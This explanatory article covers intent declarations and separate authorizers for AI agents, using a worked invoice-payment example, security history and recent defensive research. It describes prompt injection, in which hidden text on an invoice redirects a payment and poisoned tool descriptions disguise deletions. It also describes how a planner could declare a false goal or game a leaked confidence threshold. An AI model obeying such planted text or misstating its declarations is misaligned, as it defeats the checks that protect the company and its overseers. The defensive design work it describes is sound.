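# Machine-checkable intent declarations between AI planners and authorizers

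## Why separate the model that plans from the program that authorizes?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it writes can send mail, change files or move money. In the simplest design, the model also holds the credentials for those tools, so whatever it decides to do happens. A more cautious design has three components. The planner is the AI model, which reads the task and proposes actions. The authorizer is a separate, much simpler program that approves or refuses each proposal. The executor holds the credentials and carries out approved actions. Before an action runs, the planner sends the authorizer an intent declaration, which is a structured statement of what the planner proposes to do and under what authority.

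### One payment

Suppose a clerk tells a company's agent, "Pay invoice 1042 from Northwind, 480 euros, by Friday." The planner finds the invoice in the mailbox, looks up Northwind in the supplier register and fills in a declaration. Its fields give the operation, payee, amount, invoice number and latest date, and refer to the clerk's request as the authority for the payment. The authorizer compares these fields with the company's rules and with its own record of what the clerk asked for. If the fields agree with both, it passes the payment to the executor, which sends the money after logging in to the bank with a credential that the planner never receives.

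That credential allows payments of up to 10,000 euros to any of 300 suppliers. The limit is this wide because the same agent pays every supplier and some bills are large. With a million possible amounts from one cent to 10,000 euros, the bank would accept 300 million combinations of payee and amount. The clerk asked for only one of these, 480 euros to Northwind, but the credential would also allow 4,800 euros to Northwind, 480 euros to another supplier, or a second 480 euros to Northwind on Saturday.

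*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) separates whether a credential permits a call from whether the user's current request justifies it. In one of its examples, a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the model prepares one for 2350, which the credential also permits. Narrower credentials help but do not fully solve the problem. Even a credential that specified Northwind and 480 euros would leave open whether an earlier attempt had gone through before a timeout, or whether the clerk had since withdrawn the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses these cases to show that authorization depends on history as well as on the credential. It also describes how a limit can be lost. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that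 reads only "may send mail". The mail service validates that credential and cannot enforce the missing limits.

Companies have traditionally divided payment duties among people, so that whoever enters an invoice cannot also release the money. An agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payment systems can put those separate duties under a single identity, a danger that PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) raises for finance departments.

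The standard remedy in computer security is least privilege, which means giving each program only the authority its current job needs. Under strict least privilege, the agent would receive authority only for one payment of 480 euros to Northwind. A person or program would then have to derive that authority from the clerk's sentence, and do the same for every other task. The right amount of authority also depends on how the planner does the work. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent that uses the company's own machines to write a report needs less access than one that sends the records to an outside analysis service, and that the second plan discloses more than the task requires even when its access is cut to the minimum.

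### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so it had a licence to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler's licence covered that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

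Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write to every other directory, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse SYSX by name either, because someone with proper access might want to put a file there. A check for the billing file alone would miss the other sensitive files. Tymshare's rules for when a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who had invoked it, and had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular write.

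Tymshare's first fix comes close to an intent declaration. A new system call let a program specify whose authority it was using, so that a request to open the billing file under the user's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

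The invoice agent is in the compiler's position because it acts on the clerk's request with the company's authority to make payments. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it reads documents written by outsiders, who can plant text in them to redirect what the model does. For example, a line of white text at the foot of Northwind's invoice might instruct the agent to settle an overdue balance of 9,800 euros with another supplier on the list. Every field of the resulting payment would be within the credential's limits.

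Tymshare could repair its compiler, but it is doubtful that anyone can repair a language model in the same sense. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs hostile data as a command. Databases can prevent this because the engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, which makes it an "inherently confusable deputy". David C recommends putting deterministic safeguards around the model's actions, because filters on what it reads will always miss some phrasing of the attack.

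The planner needs the invoice to do its job, so withholding it is not a solution. The system should instead limit which decisions a document may settle. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence from authority: a trusted directory may supply the address of a recipient the user has already permitted, but following a document's instruction to send Bob a copy would require new authority. By the same reasoning, an invoice may supply a payment reference but cannot add a payee.

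*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested how much protection a valid, narrow credential gives on its own. An external monitor checked signed tokens before any file deletion could run. Over 1,350 sandbox trials, no file outside a token's scope was deleted. This result is less impressive than it sounds, since the checks are deterministic and 750 of the trials ended before any model call. Yet a deputy with a valid token still caused deletions inside the scope in 31 of 42 trials. This second result is more informative because it shows the effect of a monitor that enforces scope without checking whether anyone wanted the files deleted. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sandboxes, which limit where an agent's effects can reach but not what it does with the access it has.

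### The reference monitor

The requirements for a component that stands between a program and the things it can damage come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a US Air Force study of computers shared by people with different security clearances. Earlier defences had mostly kept outsiders out, but Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run programs, which is a fair description of a planner under prompt injection. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

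Such a monitor must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard. For the invoice agent, the executor must carry out only payments that come from the authorizer, and the planner must have no other route to the bank, such as a browser left logged in. The monitor must also be tamper-proof, since a planner that could edit the supplier list or the record of the clerk's request could approve its own payments. And it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that are demonstrably complete. Otherwise, nobody has grounds to believe that the check is right in every case.

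Anderson applied these tests to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of GCOS III ran with that check turned off, even while working on a user's behalf. GCOS III was also too large to pass the tests as the monitor itself, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several teams had already broken into it.

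A reference monitor does not solve the invoice problem by itself. Anderson represents permissions as a matrix, with users and programs as rows, resources as columns, and allowed operations in the cells. The cell for the agent and the payment system would read "pay listed suppliers, up to 10,000 euros", and the clerk's request would not change it. To refuse the wrong payment, the monitor also needs the clerk's request and a description of the action precise enough to compare with it.

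It also must verify that the request came from the clerk. Anderson's concept assumes that users are identified and messages are protected, and modern systems rely on two cryptographic tools for much of this. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing 480 to 4,800 changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a different message with the same one. A digital signature is a value computed from a message with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A copied message still carries a valid signature, so to prevent replays, each message must also include a number or time that the system accepts only once. Leong's monitor, which made these kinds of checks, rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed and unsigned records. A signature shows only who signed and what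 they signed, so a declaration signed by a deceived planner still carries a valid signature.

### What a simple authorizer gives up

Anderson's size requirement rules out the planner as its own judge, because nobody can analyse a large language model completely. In *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) add a theoretical argument about the limits of such analysis. An agent could simulate an arbitrary computation and delete the root directory if, and only if, the computation stops. A verifier that could decide for every agent whether it will attempt something forbidden could therefore also decide whether any computation stops. This is the halting problem, which has no general solution. Shi and colleagues conclude that fixed permissions cannot govern such agents, which goes further than their proof. An authorizer only has to recognise an attempt to pay 9,800 euros when it arrives, which is an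 easy comparison of two numbers. It does not have to predict whether the planner will ever make that attempt. Shi and colleagues also warn that a harmless-looking step can prepare for a harmful one. This is harder to answer, because a check on single actions will miss some of those cases.

A small authorizer can come close to Anderson's standard. In *Agenra* (2026), the default checks run in a compact core written in Lean, a programming language in which functions can carry machine-checked proofs. The proofs are about how the core enforces the installed policy. If nobody wrote the rule that the amount must match the request, the authorizer cannot enforce it. The authorizer can also follow its lookup rule correctly and still get a wrong address from a compromised directory. If someone tampered with the supplier register, every check would pass and Northwind's 480 euros would go to a thief's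 account.

The other drawback is limited understanding. A simple authorizer can check that 480 equals 480, but it cannot judge whether a letter announcing Northwind's new bank account is genuine, or whether 470.40 euros is the right amount because the invoice offers two percent off for early payment. It has to refuse such cases or refer them to someone. Blocking a legitimate action is called a false refusal.

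Hempel and colleagues measured this with Kairos, a monitor at the boundary of the virtual machine in which an agent runs. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions. The undefended agent completed 82.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and attacks on it succeeded 47.0% of the time. With a strict version of Kairos, which refused any action its written policy did not clear, completion was 42.7%. When Kairos held unclear actions for a language model to decide, completion rose to 85.1%. Attacks then succeeded 2.7% of the time, which differed from the strict version's rate by no more than the noise between runs. On this benchmark, rules alone roughly halved task completion, and referring unclear actions to a model restored it with no measurable loss of security. The model, which a human reviewer can replace, decides only the actions that the policy leaves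 open. The result assumes an agent that follows planted instructions but does not deliberately disguise where its data came from. If the agent does disguise this, every effect still has to pass the monitor, but the monitor may well make the wrong decision.

### Four things called "intent"

The literature uses "intent" loosely, so an authorizer that checks an action against it could be doing several different things. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats intent as what the user instructs, and compares an agent to a compiler that turns this instruction into system operations. For Shi and colleagues, intention is the agent's own plan, which the agent forms from its beliefs about the world and which an attacker may have corrupted. Zhu and Wang more carefully separate the request as the user expressed it, what the system infers from it, and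 the part of that inference that policy permits. The planner's declaration is distinct from all three.

| Sense of "intent" | In the invoice case | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's expressed request | The clerk's sentence | It leaves something out, such as which bank account |
| A system's interpretation of it | One payment of 480.00 euros to Northwind Trading, no later than Friday | The clerk meant Northwind Logistics |
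| The part that policy permits | The same payment, if the supplier is on the list and the amount is under the limit | The policy lacks a rule that the company assumed it had |
| The planner's own declaration | "Pay Northwind Trading 480.00 euros for invoice 1042" | Planted text has changed the planner's aim, or the declaration misdescribes the action |

Normally all four agree. But suppose the white text on the invoice misleads the planner into declaring a payment of 9,800 euros to another supplier. The declaration accurately describes what the planner is about to do. An authorizer that compares it only with the company's general policy will approve it, since the supplier is on the list and the amount is under 10,000 euros. An authorizer that compares it with the permitted part of the clerk's request will refuse it.

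The refusal depends on an interpretation of the request that the invoice did not influence. Zhu and Wang therefore derive the interpretation only from the authenticated user's message, never from attachments or web pages, and let it narrow the standing policy but never widen it. A bad interpretation then can't exceed the credential, but it can still be wrong within the credential's limits, which allow the 300 million possible payments. In their end-to-end tests with real models, the full system completed no unsafe action. It still accepted, at rates between 9% and 27%, authority that it should have refused, though only in drafts that did not run. They attribute most of the remaining problems to imprecise interpretations of the request. A stricter procedure removed the unsafe drafts, but the system completed substantially less work.

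## What must a planner state, and which statements can be checked?

An authorizer can catch a payment of 4,800 euros in place of 480 only if the declaration includes the amount. The same is true of the payee, the deadline and every other payment detail that could be wrong, so a complete declaration is much longer than the clerk's sentence. The invoice case needs eleven fields. Some formats add three more for the planner's purpose, reasoning and confidence.

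The authorizer should not trust the planner's statement of any of the fourteen fields. It can compute some itself from the action it is about to release and check others against a record that the planner cannot edit. It can only log the planner's stated purpose, reasoning and confidence, which may help an investigator later but give the authorizer no grounds for approval.

Suppose the clerk's request arrived on Tuesday 8 December 2026. The full declaration would then look like this:

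| Field | Declared value | What the authorizer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Acting identity | Invoice agent, session 88, for clerk 31 | Compute it from the session's login |
| Operation | pay_supplier | Compute it from the call to the bank |
| Resource | Account on file for supplier 217, Northwind Trading | Compute it from the call |
| Arguments | 480.00 euros, reference 1042 | Compute them from the call |
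| Maximum effect | One transfer of at most 480.00 euros | Compute it from the call and the known behaviour of the operation |
| Source of authority | Clerk's message 5512 | Check the stored message |
| Origin of each argument | Amount and invoice number from message 5512, account from the supplier register | Check the message and the register |
| Assumed state of the world | Invoice 1042 is unpaid | Check the ledger |
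| Expiry | End of Friday 11 December 2026 | Check the message and the clock |
| One-time number | 90417 | Check the list of used numbers |
| Task reference | Task 1187, one payment | Check the list of open tasks |
| Purpose | Settle a debt to Northwind | Log it |
| Reasoning | The clerk asked for this payment and the invoice matches | Log it |
| Confidence | 0.97 | Log it |

### Fields the authorizer can compute

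The authorizer can identify the session that sent a declaration, whatever name the planner writes in it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they run, distinguishes the person an agent acts for, the service account whose credentials it uses and the particular agent session. The invoice agent needs all three because one service account pays on behalf of every clerk.

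The planner has to choose the operation from a closed list, since no rule can cover "sort out the Northwind account". It also has to name the resource by a unique identifier, such as "supplier 217", because "Northwind" could mean Northwind Trading or Northwind Logistics.

An authorizer can most safely get the operation, resource and arguments by reading them from the call that the executor will send and ignoring any separate description. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an authorizer that works this way. In one example, a planner requests the same email in three forms, which differ only in field order or an added empty field. The authorizer rewrites all three into one standard (canonical) form and applies its policy to the result. Fatmi explicitly says the design does not address whether the planner had the right aim.

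Maximum effect is harder to check, because it depends on what the operation does as well as on its arguments. An authorizer that finds 480.00 euros in a call must still know that the operation makes a single transfer and does not set up a monthly one. Zhu and Wang assume that the software connecting each tool supplies an upper bound on the tool's effects. If the authorizer cannot establish such a bound, it refuses the action or asks the user. The bound is easy to establish for simple operations on named records and harder for tools whose side effects do not appear in the call.

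### Fields it can check against a record

The source of authority is a pointer to the clerk's message. The authorizer looks up its own stored copy, confirms that the clerk sent it, and takes the payment terms from that copy. If the planner had invented the message, the authorizer would find no stored copy.

Checking the origin of an argument is less conclusive. The authorizer can confirm that message 5512 contains the figure 480 and that the register lists this account for Northwind. It cannot determine whether the planner took the figure from the message or from the invoice, since both contain it. For a payment this hardly matters, because a value that agrees with the clerk's message is right wherever the planner found it. It matters more for the text of an email, where there is no record of the correct value to check against, so the system would have to track which data went into the text.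 Zhu and Wang concede that their own design needs such tracking to stop attacks that alter details within an action the user has already authorized.

The planner must state what it assumes about the world, because the world can change between planning and payment. If a colleague paid invoice 1042 by hand on Wednesday, the planner's proposal is out of date even though every argument is correct. The authorizer therefore reads the ledger just before release. Fatmi's authorizer also takes its own snapshot of the relevant state, and in the email example it refuses a deferred action if that state has changed.

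The one-time number prevents replays, and the expiry date lets the authorizer delete old numbers. But a planner could still mistakenly declare the same payment again with a new number. The task reference lets the authorizer catch that duplicate, because task 1187 allows only one payment. The reference can also link an action to the agent's earlier ones. Errico's example is an agent that may read customer data and may send email. Each action is acceptable alone, but together they may leak the data, and an authorizer needs a record of the session to detect this.

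### The Intent Declaration Primitive

Fields that an authorizer can only log are central to the standard proposed in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026). Sato argues that existing credentials establish what an agent may do but do not record why it acted. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The latest version, 05, is dated 30 June 2026 and expires on 30 December.

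Sato's standard declaration has eleven required fields. Seven hold the step number, the time, the name of the requested action, and identifiers for the declaration, the session, the object to be changed and the credential. The other four hold the planner's goal, the basis of its reasoning, a confidence level between 0 and 1, and its view of whether a person should decide. No required field holds an amount or a payee. A developer could put these in an optional field for extra data, but Sato gives no rule for checking them there.

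The planner must submit the declaration in the same call that requests the action. The authorizer first rejects declarations that are missing, malformed or repeated, or that refer to the wrong object or credential. It then signs the whole declaration and writes it to a tamper-evident log before applying its policy. This order is the most useful part of the proposal because, if a payment goes wrong, investigators have an account that the planner gave before anyone knew the outcome. How firmly they can rely on it depends on the installation. At Sato's lowest level of conformance, the authorizer may be a library inside the agent's own program, and Sato describes the protection against suppressed records at that level as only "probabilistic".

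After the action, the authorizer checks whether the declared and executed action names are identical strings. This check would miss a wrong amount on the invoice, because both names would be "pay_supplier" whether the executor sent 480 euros or 4,800. It also happens too late to prevent anything. An authorizer could compare the names before the action, since the planner submits the action and the declaration together.

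A planner can pass this check while declaring a false goal. Suppose the white text misleads the planner into declaring that it wants to settle invoice 1042 and then paying 9,800 euros to another supplier. The declared action name still matches the one in the log. Sato recognises this limit under the heading "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", and argues that the declaration is valuable for accountability because a planner that departs from it leaves an inconsistency for auditors to find. But comparing names would not reveal an inconsistency in this example, because the planner performed the action it named.

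Sato also defines a reduced declaration for simpler agents, which omits the goal, reasoning and confidence. Sato warns that it gives less accountability, which is true for an investigator. The omissions matter little to the approval decision, because the reduced version keeps every required field that the authorizer can verify. It also keeps the planner's view of whether a person should decide. The authorizer cannot verify that view and can safely act on it only when the planner asks for a human decision. The action then waits even if the policy would allow it, so a false request delays the action and takes a reviewer's time but releases no money.

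### A confidence rule with three meanings

Confidence is riskier, because a policy may give more freedom to a planner that declares higher confidence. Sato accepts that the authorizer cannot verify the number when it arrives, and forbids using it as the only basis for extra privileges. The authorizer must also issue a warning when a planner's confidence differs greatly from its results over ten or more declarations, with a default threshold of 0.40.

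The draft defines the relevant ratio in two opposite ways. In the prose, it is the number of confident declarations (0.80 or higher) divided by the number that the authorizer refused or sent to a person. In the data format, it is the refused number divided by the confident number. Sato then explains the result as the share of confident declarations that ended in refusal or referral, which is a third quantity, because the data format counts all refusals in the window and not only those of confident declarations. Three invented windows of ten declarations give these results:

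| Ten declarations | Prose | Data format | Sato's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten confident, one refused | 10 ÷ 1 = 10, warning | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10, no warning | 10%, no warning |
| Three confident, all refused; five of the other seven refused | 3 ÷ 8 = 0.38, no warning | 8 ÷ 3 = 2.67, warning | 100%, warning |
| Five confident, none refused; three of the other five refused | 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67, warning | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60, warning | 0%, no warning |

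The prose version warns about a planner that was right to be confident nine times out of ten, and misses one that was wrong every time. The data-format version gets both right but wrongly warns about the third planner, which was confident only about actions that the authorizer approved. A developer should implement the version in the explanation, because only it gives sensible results for all three.

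Even the corrected rule compares confidence with the authorizer's decisions, not with what happened afterwards. If the planner confidently proposes paying 9,800 euros to the wrong supplier and the policy allows it, the payment counts as a success. Sato forbids guidance that reveals thresholds, but one of Sato's examples of guidance after a refusal includes the minimum confidence for a retry, 0.75, so a planner that receives it can simply declare that value.

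### Certificates derived from the user's request

One step in Sato's draft relies less on the planner. Before a session begins, a person can authorize a statement of the expected outcome, which the authorizer then signs. The outcome is a target state for an object, such as "paid" for an invoice, so it does not specify the amount or the account.

Zhu and Wang go further by taking the interpretation of the request from the user's message instead of from the planner. Their gateway, which acts as the authorizer, records this interpretation in an intent certificate. The certificate contains a digest of the message and identifies the user, session and application. It lists allowed and forbidden kinds of action, limits on resources and effects, an expiry time, and the versions of the policy and tool list in force. It also sets the most permissive outcome the gateway may choose. The possible outcomes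 range from refusal, through a draft for review, to immediate execution. Their sample certificate, for a summary of one week's records, forbids all changes and exports and expires after five minutes.

A request with several steps gets several certificates. If a user wants to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate covers only the search. The gateway issues a second one after the user picks the record to delete. Each certificate also includes the gateway's confidence score for its interpretation, and a low score can only make the gateway more cautious.

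Zhu and Wang express their rule that a request may narrow the company's standing policy but never widen it as *P*<sub>session</sub>(*u*) ⪯ *P*<sub>static</sub>(*a*), where *u* is the user's request, *a* is the application and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". A call goes ahead only if it meets three conditions together:

- the standing policy allows the call
- the certificate is valid
- the call fits the certificate's limits

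The first condition enforces the rule, but a certificate for 10,000 euros to any listed supplier would also obey the rule. Confining the agent to the user's request requires two more conditions that don't follow from the rule. The certificate must be no broader than the request, and the tool's real effect must stay within the estimate.

Zhu and Wang first tested enforcement without a language model, on 176 cases for which they had written the correct certificates. Of these, 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. With the standing policy alone, all 74 either exposed a high-risk tool that the request did not justify or led the gateway to accept an action that did not fit the request. With the certificates, none did. This confirms that the gateway enforces a good certificate, but Zhu and Wang wrote both the tests and the answers. No unsafe action ran under either condition, because the underlying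 system already held risky changes as drafts.

Zhu and Wang ran 306 end-to-end trials in which three open-weight models wrote the certificates and planned the actions. In the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the gateway accepted 40 over-broad drafts. In 24 of them, the planner proposed a larger amount than the user had requested, and the certificate's limits were missing or too loose to stop it. In the other 16, a poisoned tool description led to a draft that disguised a deletion as an ordinary new record. Even a draft that has not run takes a reviewer's time and might mislead the reviewer into approving it. They did not run the same models without certificates, so it is unclear how much the certificates contributed to the absence of unsafe executions.

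A separate test of 55 requests per model helps explain the loose limits. The models correctly identified the kind of action, such as creating something, in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact resource limits in only 18% to 58%.

The system was also not very useful. In 108 trials with legitimate requests, it completed no task outright and produced 36 reviewable drafts. Most of the failures came from malformed planner calls, which occurred in 67 trials, rather than from refusals on principle. The stricter procedure, tested only by rescoring these recorded trials, removed the over-broad drafts but kept only 15 of the 36 legitimate drafts. Zhu and Wang wrote its rules after studying the failures, so it may perform worse on new cases.

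### Why purpose resists checking

An authorizer might still try to test the planner's claim that it is paying to settle a debt. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) works out what such a test would involve. Its main example is HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which lets hospital staff use patient records for treatment or billing but not for gossip. Earlier enforcement systems assumed that someone had already labelled each action with its purpose. A planner that fills in a purpose field labels its own actions.

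On their account, an action is for a purpose if and only if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. They represent planning as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. Here the reward measures how well an action serves the purpose. The value of an action *a* in state *s* is:

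*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An optimal plan takes the most valuable action in every state. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude redundant actions, which could be removed and leave the purpose equally well served. An action can still be for a purpose without being necessary to it. A physician who needs either a specialist's opinion or an MRI scan acts for the purpose of diagnosis by getting either one.

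*Formalizing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, a poster on the same work, applies this to a rule that physicians may send X-rays elsewhere only to reach a diagnosis. An X-ray enables a diagnosis with probability 0.9. If it does not, sending it for further analysis enables one with probability 0.8. Let a diagnosis be worth 1 and let γ be 0.9. If the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 1, while sending the X-ray away first reduces this to 0.9. The optimal plan therefore does not include sending it, and a physician who does so violates the rule. If the X-ray is unclear, an immediate diagnosis is impossible and sending the X-ray is worth at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so sending it is legitimate. In both cases the physician might take the X-ray, send it and then diagnose, so an auditor can distinguish the cases only by knowing what the X-ray showed.

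Even with this knowledge, an auditor can disprove a purpose but not prove one. In a longer version of the example, the physician owns the practice that analyses the X-ray, so both treatment and profit could explain the referral. The same actions can serve different purposes, so "the auditor can never be sure of the purposes behind an action" (*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, 2011). The auditor can rule out treatment if no optimal plan for treatment includes the referral, but if one does, treatment is only a possible explanation. The definition itself seems sound, since it matched people's use of the word "purpose" much better than an earlier definition did in a 2012 survey by the same researchers, but an auditor observes only actions and not the planning behind them.

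For invoice 1042, the authorizer can refuse a payment to another supplier, or a second payment once the ledger lists the invoice as paid, by checking the resource and the ledger. The stated purpose of settling the debt also rules out both payments, but the authorizer doesn't need to read it. Purpose matters more when the harm would come later. A planner would make the same request to read every supplier's bank details whether it was looking for a changed account or preparing to leak the list.

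A strict version of this test would also cause false refusals. It would refuse a planner that looked up Northwind twice, because the second lookup was redundant, even though the planner's aim was good. The authorizer would also need a model of the states, actions and probabilities in the accounts department, which would make it much larger than the small program Anderson requires.

### A purpose stated by the deployer

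The company that deploys an agent can instead state in advance what the agent is for. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, measured how much such a statement helps a language model classify requests. The study's Intent Profile has five parts: the agent's mission, its permitted tasks, the conditions for using its tools, its limits on data, and the behaviour it must refuse or escalate. A model extracts the profile from company policy, a description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. Company policy prevails if these sources conflict. Neither the planner nor the user, whose request may itself be improper, contributes to the profile.

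The classifier sorted 887 synthetic samples, written for 35 agents, into legitimate requests, malicious requests, innocent requests outside the agent's role, and deliberate attempts to misuse the agent for other work. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Averaged over the four classes, F1 was 43% with no information about the agent, 45% with the agent's original policies and configuration, and 79% with the profile. The largest gain was for innocent requests outside the agent's role, where F1 rose from 8% with the original documents to 76% with the profile.

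The profile was drawn from the original documents, so the benefit apparently came from organising their information. The gain may differ in size at real companies, because the policies were short synthetic texts. The same model, MAI-Thinking-1, extracted the profiles and decided which samples to keep, so its reading of an agent's purpose may have shaped both. However, people reviewed 100 of the accepted samples and found 98 of the labels correct.

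A second test used more than 10,000 completed runs from AgentDojo, where the state of the simulated environment shows whether an attack succeeded. Copty and colleagues measured how well each monitor ranked successful attacks above other runs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.843 without information about the agent, 0.897 with its configuration and 0.949 with the profile. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares actions with the user's request, scored 0.909. But at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, 96% of AlignmentCheck's alarms were correct, against 76% for the profile-based monitor, and the two found similar shares of the attacks. Only 97 runs were free of attacks, too few to estimate reliably how often either monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

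A deployment purpose is also too general to replace the clerk's request, because paying 9,800 euros to a listed supplier fits an invoice agent's purpose.

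## How do blockchain accounts check signed intents and session keys?

A blockchain account can be its own authorizer. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain by running the same transactions and agreeing on the results. Ethereum, the blockchain used by all the standards in this section, also stores programs called smart contracts on its ledger. When a contract holds money, its code determines which payments go through. In the invoice example, the company could hold euro stablecoins, tokens designed to be worth one euro each, and pay Northwind with them.

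An ordinary Ethereum account has no code of its own, and the network carries out any valid transaction signed with its private key. A planner that held the key could send the whole balance to anyone, so the key grants broader access than the bank login with its limit of 10,000 euros. Account abstraction replaces this fixed rule with a contract that checks validity by the account's own rules. According to OpenZeppelin's *Account Abstraction*, such accounts can use any verification logic. A company could require two signatures for large payments or let a temporary key make only small ones.

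### From signature to payment

The main standard for these accounts is Ethereum's *ERC-4337*. Its central contract, the EntryPoint, went live on 1 March 2023, according to Alchemy's *What is account abstraction*, and the standard became final in 2026. Instead of an ordinary transaction, the user or agent submits a UserOperation. This is a record that contains the account's address, a one-time number (nonce), the encoded call that the account should make, limits on fees, and a signature. It then goes through four steps:

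1. The signer computes a digest of the fields, the network's identifier and the EntryPoint's address, and signs it. The signature is therefore invalid on any other network.
2. A bundler, which is a computer that packs many operations into one transaction, simulates the account's validation code and drops the operation if it fails. The bundler repeats the check before it submits the transaction.
3. On the ledger, the EntryPoint checks the nonce and calls the account's validation function. The account checks the signature, pays the fee and can return a time window in which the operation is valid.
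4. The EntryPoint then makes the call contained in the operation, and the account carries it out.

The standard separates validation from execution mainly to protect bundlers. Before running a long operation, a bundler must confirm that it will receive its fee. Otherwise, an attacker could flood it with operations that fail at the last moment. Bundlers also restrict what validation code may read, because another transaction could change shared data after the simulation and make validation fail. An account can easily check a signature or an expiry date during validation, but a check that depends on other contracts' records may have to wait until execution.

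The nonce has two parts, a 192-bit channel and a 64-bit sequence number that starts at zero in each channel. An account could enforce the task reference from the invoice declaration by reserving channel 1187 for task 1187 and accepting only sequence number zero in that channel, so the task could never produce a second operation.

The EntryPoint must call an account only with the data in the operation, and only after that account's validation has passed. This binds the approval to one exact call, but it also concentrates risk in the EntryPoint contract, so the standard calls for experts to audit and formally verify it. Each account's own code can then be short enough to meet Anderson's size requirement. However, an account that checks only the signature doesn't limit the amount, so it will accept an operation for 4,800 euros as well as one for 480.

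### Adding code to an ordinary account

ERC-4337 originally required a contract account with its own address. In the retrospective *ERC-4337*, Lee (2026), a developer who spent years building on the standard, finds little evidence that users moved from established accounts in large numbers. Lee concludes that the standard's main proven uses are accounts that apps create for their users and operations whose fees someone else pays.

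EIP-7702 lets an ordinary account run a contract's code, so its owner no longer has to move to a new account. It took effect on Ethereum in May 2025, according to *ACP-209*, a proposal by Buttolph, Schlosberg and colleagues to copy it on another blockchain. The owner signs an authorization that names the contract, which is already on the ledger. The account keeps its address and balance, and it can now group several calls into one transaction, let someone else pay its fees and accept keys with reduced privileges.

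However, Safe, which makes contract accounts, warns developers that the original private key can still sign transactions after the upgrade. The new code limits a temporary key given to an agent but does not restrict anyone who has the original key, so a company that upgrades its account must still keep that key away from the planner.

The upgrade also complicates binding, because the owner can later point the account to different code. ERC-4337 lets the signer include the code's address in the digest. If the signer leaves it out and the code changes after signing, the EntryPoint may still run the operation, and the same call might have a different effect.

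### Signing an outcome

A UserOperation fixes the call that the account will make. In blockchain trading, an "intent" is a signed order that fixes an outcome and leaves the route open. Suppose the company holds dollar stablecoins and needs euros for Northwind's invoice. It signs an order to give up 560 dollars if it receives at least 480 euros in its own account by noon on Friday. Traders known as solvers compete to fill the order, usually with their own funds, and a settlement contract releases the dollars to a solver that meets the terms. The contract would treat proposed fills as follows:

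| Proposed fill | Decision |
|---|---|
| 480 euros to the company on Thursday | Accept |
| 489 euros to the company on Thursday | Accept |
| 479.99 euros to the company on Thursday | Refuse, below the minimum |
| 480 euros to a different account on Thursday | Refuse, wrong recipient |
| 480 euros to the company at 13:00 on Friday | Refuse, too late |
| A second fill of the same order | Refuse, already used |

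Suppose that 560 dollars would buy 490 euros after all costs. A solver that delivers 480 keeps the other 10, and the contract accepts this because the company signed for 480. Many order systems reduce this loss with a Dutch auction, in which the required amount starts high and falls. If it starts at 495 euros and falls by one euro a minute, a solver breaks even after five minutes and can keep one euro after six. If it waits longer for a bigger profit, a rival may fill the order first. A solver without rivals can wait fifteen minutes, until the requirement reaches the signed minimum of 480.

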